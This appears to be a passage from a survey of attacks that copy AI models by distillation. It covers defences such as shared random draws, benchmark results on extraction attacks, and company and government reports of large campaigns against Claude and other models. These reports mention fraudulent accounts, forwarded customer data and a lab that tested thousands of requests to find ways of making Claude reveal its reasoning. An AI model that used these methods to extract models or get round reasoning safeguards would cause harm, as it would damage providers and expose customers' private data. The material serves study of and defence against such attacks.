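All these results depend on the copier not having enough ordinary inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi state this assumption, and they did not test a copier with a large supply of images like the training data. If the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point, a copier who sends similar images should get nearly the same answers as from an undefended server. With truthful answers, 10,000 randomly chosen training images gave Oliynyk and colleagues a copy with 91% agreement, and this defence should hardly change that.

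In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of answer-altering defences in general. These defences usually assume that a copier's queries are further from the training data than customers' queries are, but malicious queries are hard to identify in practice.

This is the clearest conflict with the halfspace experiments, where the averaging learner succeeds by sending random directions that need not resemble real data. A detector could recognise many of those directions as unusual, and the server would then answer them wrongly almost every time instead of slightly less than half the time. If it did so for every query, the average would point exactly opposite to the true normal, and more samples would only make the copier more certain of the wrong answer. Random sampling works against this defence only if the samples come from the kind of data that the server answers truthfully.

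Choosing queries could make the attacker's results worse than random sampling would. Uncertainty sampling will often pick inputs about which the original model is also uncertain, and this defence gives misleading answers to exactly those inputs. No published test has isolated this effect by comparing random and uncertain inputs from the same pool.

### Language models that share their random draws

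A language model usually chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so two identical prompts can get different answers. This randomness does not protect the model, because a copier wants to learn the probabilities themselves and can estimate them from many independent answers.

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, leave the probabilities unchanged but make the answers less independent. They aim to stop a copier who spreads queries over many accounts so that each looks like an ordinary customer. The server sorts prompts into buckets of similar meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent to each bucket. The bucket and the count together determine the random numbers used to generate the answer.

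A person's third question about fractions therefore uses different random numbers from their first two, and the answers have the same quality and variety as before. But every account's third question about fractions uses the same random numbers, so a copier with many accounts may collect many near-copies of one answer.

In the simplest version, which ignores prompts, K accounts that each collect T answers all receive the same T answers. The usual bound on the gap between a copy's training error and its error on new data is then proportional to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts and 20,000 answers each, the million answers provide no more information than 20,000, and the bound is about seven times larger.

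With prompts, the theorem shows a clear disadvantage for the copier only if the prompts fall into far fewer buckets than there are accounts. The image test had 250 buckets and 50 accounts, so it did not meet this condition, but the defence can still work there. If each account spreads its queries evenly over the buckets, the 50 accounts together use only 20,000 different sets of random numbers. Each bucket held four kinds of image, so the million images would include at most 80,000 different images.

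Diao and colleagues trained a small image generator on the outputs of two larger ones. They varied how much of the random noise the accounts shared and how often the server put a query in the right bucket. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Noise shared, and queries in the right bucket | Copy of the larger model | Copy of the smaller model |
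|---|---|---|
| 0% (no defence) | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| 100% | 29.8 | 25.9 |

At 70%, the copies were almost as good as without the defence, so the sharing has to be nearly complete to make them much worse. The images that a single honest user received from the larger model scored 2.1.

For language models, Diao and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems, each worded in ten ways. Similar prompts were given the same random numbers 70% of the time. The table gives the copies' test scores before and after training on the original model's answers.

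| Test | Copy's starting model | Before training | Independent answers | Shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
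| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The copies kept 56% to 81% of the improvement that independent answers would have given them. (On GSM8K, the paper's text reports larger reductions than its table supports.) The comparison does not include a copy trained on one account's answers alone, which would show how much the additional accounts still contributed.

The defence works against both passive and active copiers, because it removes the independence that the theory of random samples requires. A copier who uses a fixed list of prompts fares no better than one who chooses prompts based on earlier answers. Even someone who buys conversation logs would be affected if many customers had asked similar questions. But a copier with one account still gets independent answers, so the operator needs to limit how many queries each account can send. Copiers with very varied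 prompts also lose less, because their prompts are spread over more buckets. Storing coin tosses for groups of similar inputs has the same weakness against random samples from a halfspace.

Honest users with one account lose no answer quality. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who test a model from many accounts would see less varied answers, and suggest giving them separate access. They give no formal guarantee against copiers who adapt to the defence.

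### Fixed prompts and follow-up questions

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* benchmarks attacks that use fixed prompts and attacks that construct their own. In the simplest attack, SeqKD, the copier takes prompts from the shared pool and trains directly on the answers. QEDKS also trains on full answers, but starts with three questions and expands them using templates and follow-ups to earlier answers. Of its 1,000 queries, 499 were follow-ups, so it is an active learner that constructs its own inputs.

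The truthful comparison copied a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. The table gives average accuracy on six public tests and the similarity of the copy's answers to the original's. Similarity is 1 for identical answers and roughly 0 for unrelated texts.

| Queries | Fixed prompts: accuracy | Follow-ups: accuracy | Fixed prompts: similarity | Follow-ups: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
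| 100 | 60.7% | 59.9% | 0.343 | 0.350 |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 59.1% | 0.337 | 0.349 |
| 10,000 | 60.5% | 57.7% | 0.139 | 0.350 |

Fixed prompts gave slightly better accuracy at every budget, while follow-ups preserved similarity much better at 10,000 queries. A hundred times more queries did not improve accuracy with either method. The smaller model had already been trained to follow instructions, so most of its accuracy probably came from that training rather than from the copied answers.

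The benchmark then used a pair of Qwen models and 1,000 queries to test three defences that change the text of the answers. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) favours tokens that should increase a copy's errors. DOGe trains the model's output layer to produce text that is less useful for training a copy. Trace Rewriting uses a language model to rewrite each answer before the server releases it. The table shows the accuracy of copies made by SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA. SODA uses the fixed prompts but trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to those of an earlier copy.

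| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (fixed prompts) | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA (fixed prompts) | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS (follow-ups) | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

Most changes were below one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The largest was a loss of 3.5 points for follow-ups under ADS, which also lowered their similarity score from 0.142 to −0.074. This loss fits the halfspace result that altered answers hurt active learners most, but differences in training could also explain it. QEDKS trained its copy for twice as many passes over the data as SeqKD, with a learning rate ten times higher, so its copy may have learned more from the answers, good or bad. Even after this loss, the QEDKS copy was more accurate than both copies made with fixed prompts.

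The benchmark always took the original's most likely next token, so the unaltered answers contained no randomness. Its results therefore cannot show how well a defence like that of Diao and colleagues works, because such a defence has no effect without random draws to share. The benchmark also does not measure how much worse the altered answers are for honest users, so even the 3.5-point loss cannot be weighed against the harm to them.

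The follow-up questions were also much easier to recognise. Two of the three detectors flagged every batch of 50 QEDKS queries but at most 5% of the SeqKD batches. Neither raised a false alarm on four batches of ordinary traffic, though four are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. An operator who altered answers only for suspicious traffic would have caught the active copier here, but would have altered few of the answers sent to the copier with fixed prompts.

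## Observations of deployed services

In 2026, companies that sell access to language models published figures on how competitors copy those models. The companies gathered the figures in their own investigations and released them to support accusations, but the figures are still the main public evidence of how copiers of commercial models obtain their inputs. Some copiers send prompts aimed at particular skills, while others collect the questions that ordinary people ask.

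### Prompts aimed at particular skills

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying the company's Claude language models. It alleges that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions |
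| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, tool use |

According to Anthropic, the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. One typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A single such prompt looks harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A random sample of customers' questions would not show this pattern, so the laboratories had evidently chosen their prompts.

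The laboratories were not necessarily active learners, because a laboratory could write a million programming tasks in advance and send them in any order. The February account does not show that Claude's answers determined which tasks came next. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but it was reacting to the release rather than to an answer.

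DeepSeek reportedly had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which comes closer to active learning. Such grades can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, in which the copy writes the answers and each round of grades changes what it writes next. If DeepSeek used Claude's grades this way, its later queries depended on Claude's earlier replies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the other example. One laboratory tested over 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would make Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The laboratory used the replies to choose its techniques, but may not have learned from them which tasks would be most useful for training its copy.

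OpenAI and Google made similar complaints on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a US House committee in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning to a longer process of generating data, cleaning it and training on preferences between answers. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

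### Larger counts by September

In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a further accusation, against operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic's letter to US senators cited 28.8 million requests and about 25,000 accounts, according to RTVI's *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*, which draws on the Washington Post. Anthropic's September report gives a much higher count for Alibaba and adds other laboratories.

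| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Inputs that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Programming and other long tasks, with a fixed instruction to write out the reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Include requests from its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Include requests from its own customers |
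| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Largely Claude's earlier reasoning, sent back for cleaning |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Conversations between its own models and their users |

The exchange counts can't be ranked because they cover such different periods, and an exchange doesn't always produce a new training example. Zhipu mostly used Claude to tidy up reasoning it had already collected, so its 3.4 million exchanges may have produced far fewer new examples.

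Alibaba's campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured. Its operators chose the subjects and added the same instruction to every request. This let them control what kind of answer they got, but a fixed instruction cannot depend on earlier replies. A copier can therefore collect 151 million targeted answers without using active learning.

### Customers' own questions

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi also sent Claude material their own users had written. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had produced them. Xiaomi saved conversations with its models and later replayed them to Claude. The forwarded material included names, email addresses and company data, and Anthropic believes the customers were mostly unaware of this.

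Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. At that rate, forwarded requests would make up about an eighth of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot for May to July.

Collecting customers' conversations with Claude is passive learning from natural data, even though the laboratories did some selecting. DeepSeek, for example, picked out requests from people using certain programming tools. That narrows the sample to one group of customers, but the choice does not depend on Claude's earlier answers. Within a conversation, people react to earlier answers, so successive messages are not independent samples. However, they choose their follow-up questions to get their own work done, not to train a copy.

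Customers' requests are attractive to a copier because they are the kind of input the copy will have to handle. In Oliynyk and colleagues' image experiments, using a pool of suitable inputs improved agreement between the copy and the original model far more than optimising the queries within a pool. The same may be true of language models, but Anthropic's figures cannot be used to test this.

### The trade in conversation logs

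A copier can also obtain answers without sending any queries. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. The people in those conversations had used Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which recorded the exchanges and sold them. Some resellers that provide Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it also save their customers' conversations to sell.

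MiniMax allegedly set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax built it to collect conversations for training.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), an article of 18 September based partly on reporting by Bloomberg, also describes foreign developers buying logs of other people's conversations. According to the article, this trade is much harder to stop than direct copying because the conversations come from legitimate users. Anthropic, however, reports that many resellers serve ordinary people through fraudulent accounts, so banning those accounts would cut off some of the supply. Demand for such access seems large, as RTVI reports that Anthropic has blocked nearly 700,000 accounts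 used in China.

Buying logs is close to passive learning in the strict sense, but the logs are not a random sample of everything people ask Claude. They overrepresent people who use intermediaries, and a vendor or buyer may keep only the conversations that look useful.

None of these accounts gives the size of the trade. Anthropic's counts cover only traffic it noticed and traced to a laboratory, and repetitive prompts are easier to notice than ordinary questions. Targeted campaigns could therefore dominate the figures even if bought logs were just as important. Latent Space raised a similar doubt about the February figures. Anthropic caught MiniMax in the middle of a campaign, while DeepSeek may have done most of its copying earlier or hidden it better.

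### What fell by 90 to 99%

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers. The percentage refers to these tokens, not to the number of final answers distillers collect or the quality of their copies.

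The defences concentrate on the same text. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of measure:

- Anthropic restricts how reasoning can move between accounts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page, explains that customers receive the reasoning in encrypted form. On several recent models, only the account that created it, or a linked account, can have Claude read it again. Many accounts also can no longer alter the earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning.
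- A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- Anthropic bans accounts, caps their use and charges for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive.

The filters also affect honest customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software and that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the filters block by mistake. If the false-positive rate applies to individual requests, a developer who sends a million legitimate requests could have up to a thousand blocked. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic.

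The reported fall mostly excludes data gathered from ordinary users. Purchased logs that contain only questions and final answers have no reasoning tokens, so the percentage would stay the same even if sales of these logs doubled. The restrictions do affect logs that include encrypted reasoning, because a buyer can no longer recover that reasoning just by using another account. A laboratory that forwards its customers' requests may lose access to Claude's reasoning but keep the questions and answers.

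These measures also differ from output randomisation because they withhold material instead of falsifying it. The answers a copier does receive are as reliable as any other customer's and have no added noise to average out.

Even for reasoning tokens, the figure depends on Anthropic recognising extraction. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured the fall on its own platform, without an independent audit. Distillers may also have gone to other providers. For example, according to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu gave up trying to copy one Claude model's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Clubic adds that Anthropic does not know how long the new defences will hold.

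One company's defences therefore depend partly on what others do. In April, The Insider's *OpenAI, Google и Anthropic объединились, чтобы остановить кражу своих ИИ-технологий Китаем* relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Governments could also act against the resellers, who supply both access and logs. Tal Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to do so.

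### Replies and attribution

None of the three laboratories accused in February had replied when Latent Space wrote about the allegations. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government has rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses those claims to contain Chinese developers.

Computer Weekly raises a different objection, that the accusers also trained their models on other people's work without permission. This bears on whether the complaint is fair, not on whether the copying took place. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their practices differed from those of the Chinese companies, and none replied before publication.

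Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, using account and network records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check those records. The American companies also share information, so one company's accusation does not independently confirm another's.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness", in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report. Its list adds StepFun but leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The advisory gives the accusations official support, but the US government is competing with China over AI.

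RTVI cites a February 2025 study by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that found signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models it examined. In intensive tests, Alibaba's Qwen wrongly identified itself as Claude almost a third of the time. However, a model could pick up that mistake from Claude conversations posted online, and it can't be used to determine whether any training data came from targeted prompts or from logs.

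### How much the copies gained

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a copy learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure and notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a copy worse. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures do not quantify how much China's wider AI sector relies on distillation.

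People also disagree about how close the copies come to the originals. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) quotes the claim in a White House memorandum of 23 April that models made through unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic replies that this is no longer always true and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. But a distilled model's strengths can also come from other training, so its performance alone does not show how much it gained from copying.

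No public study compares copies trained on conversation logs with copies trained on targeted prompts.
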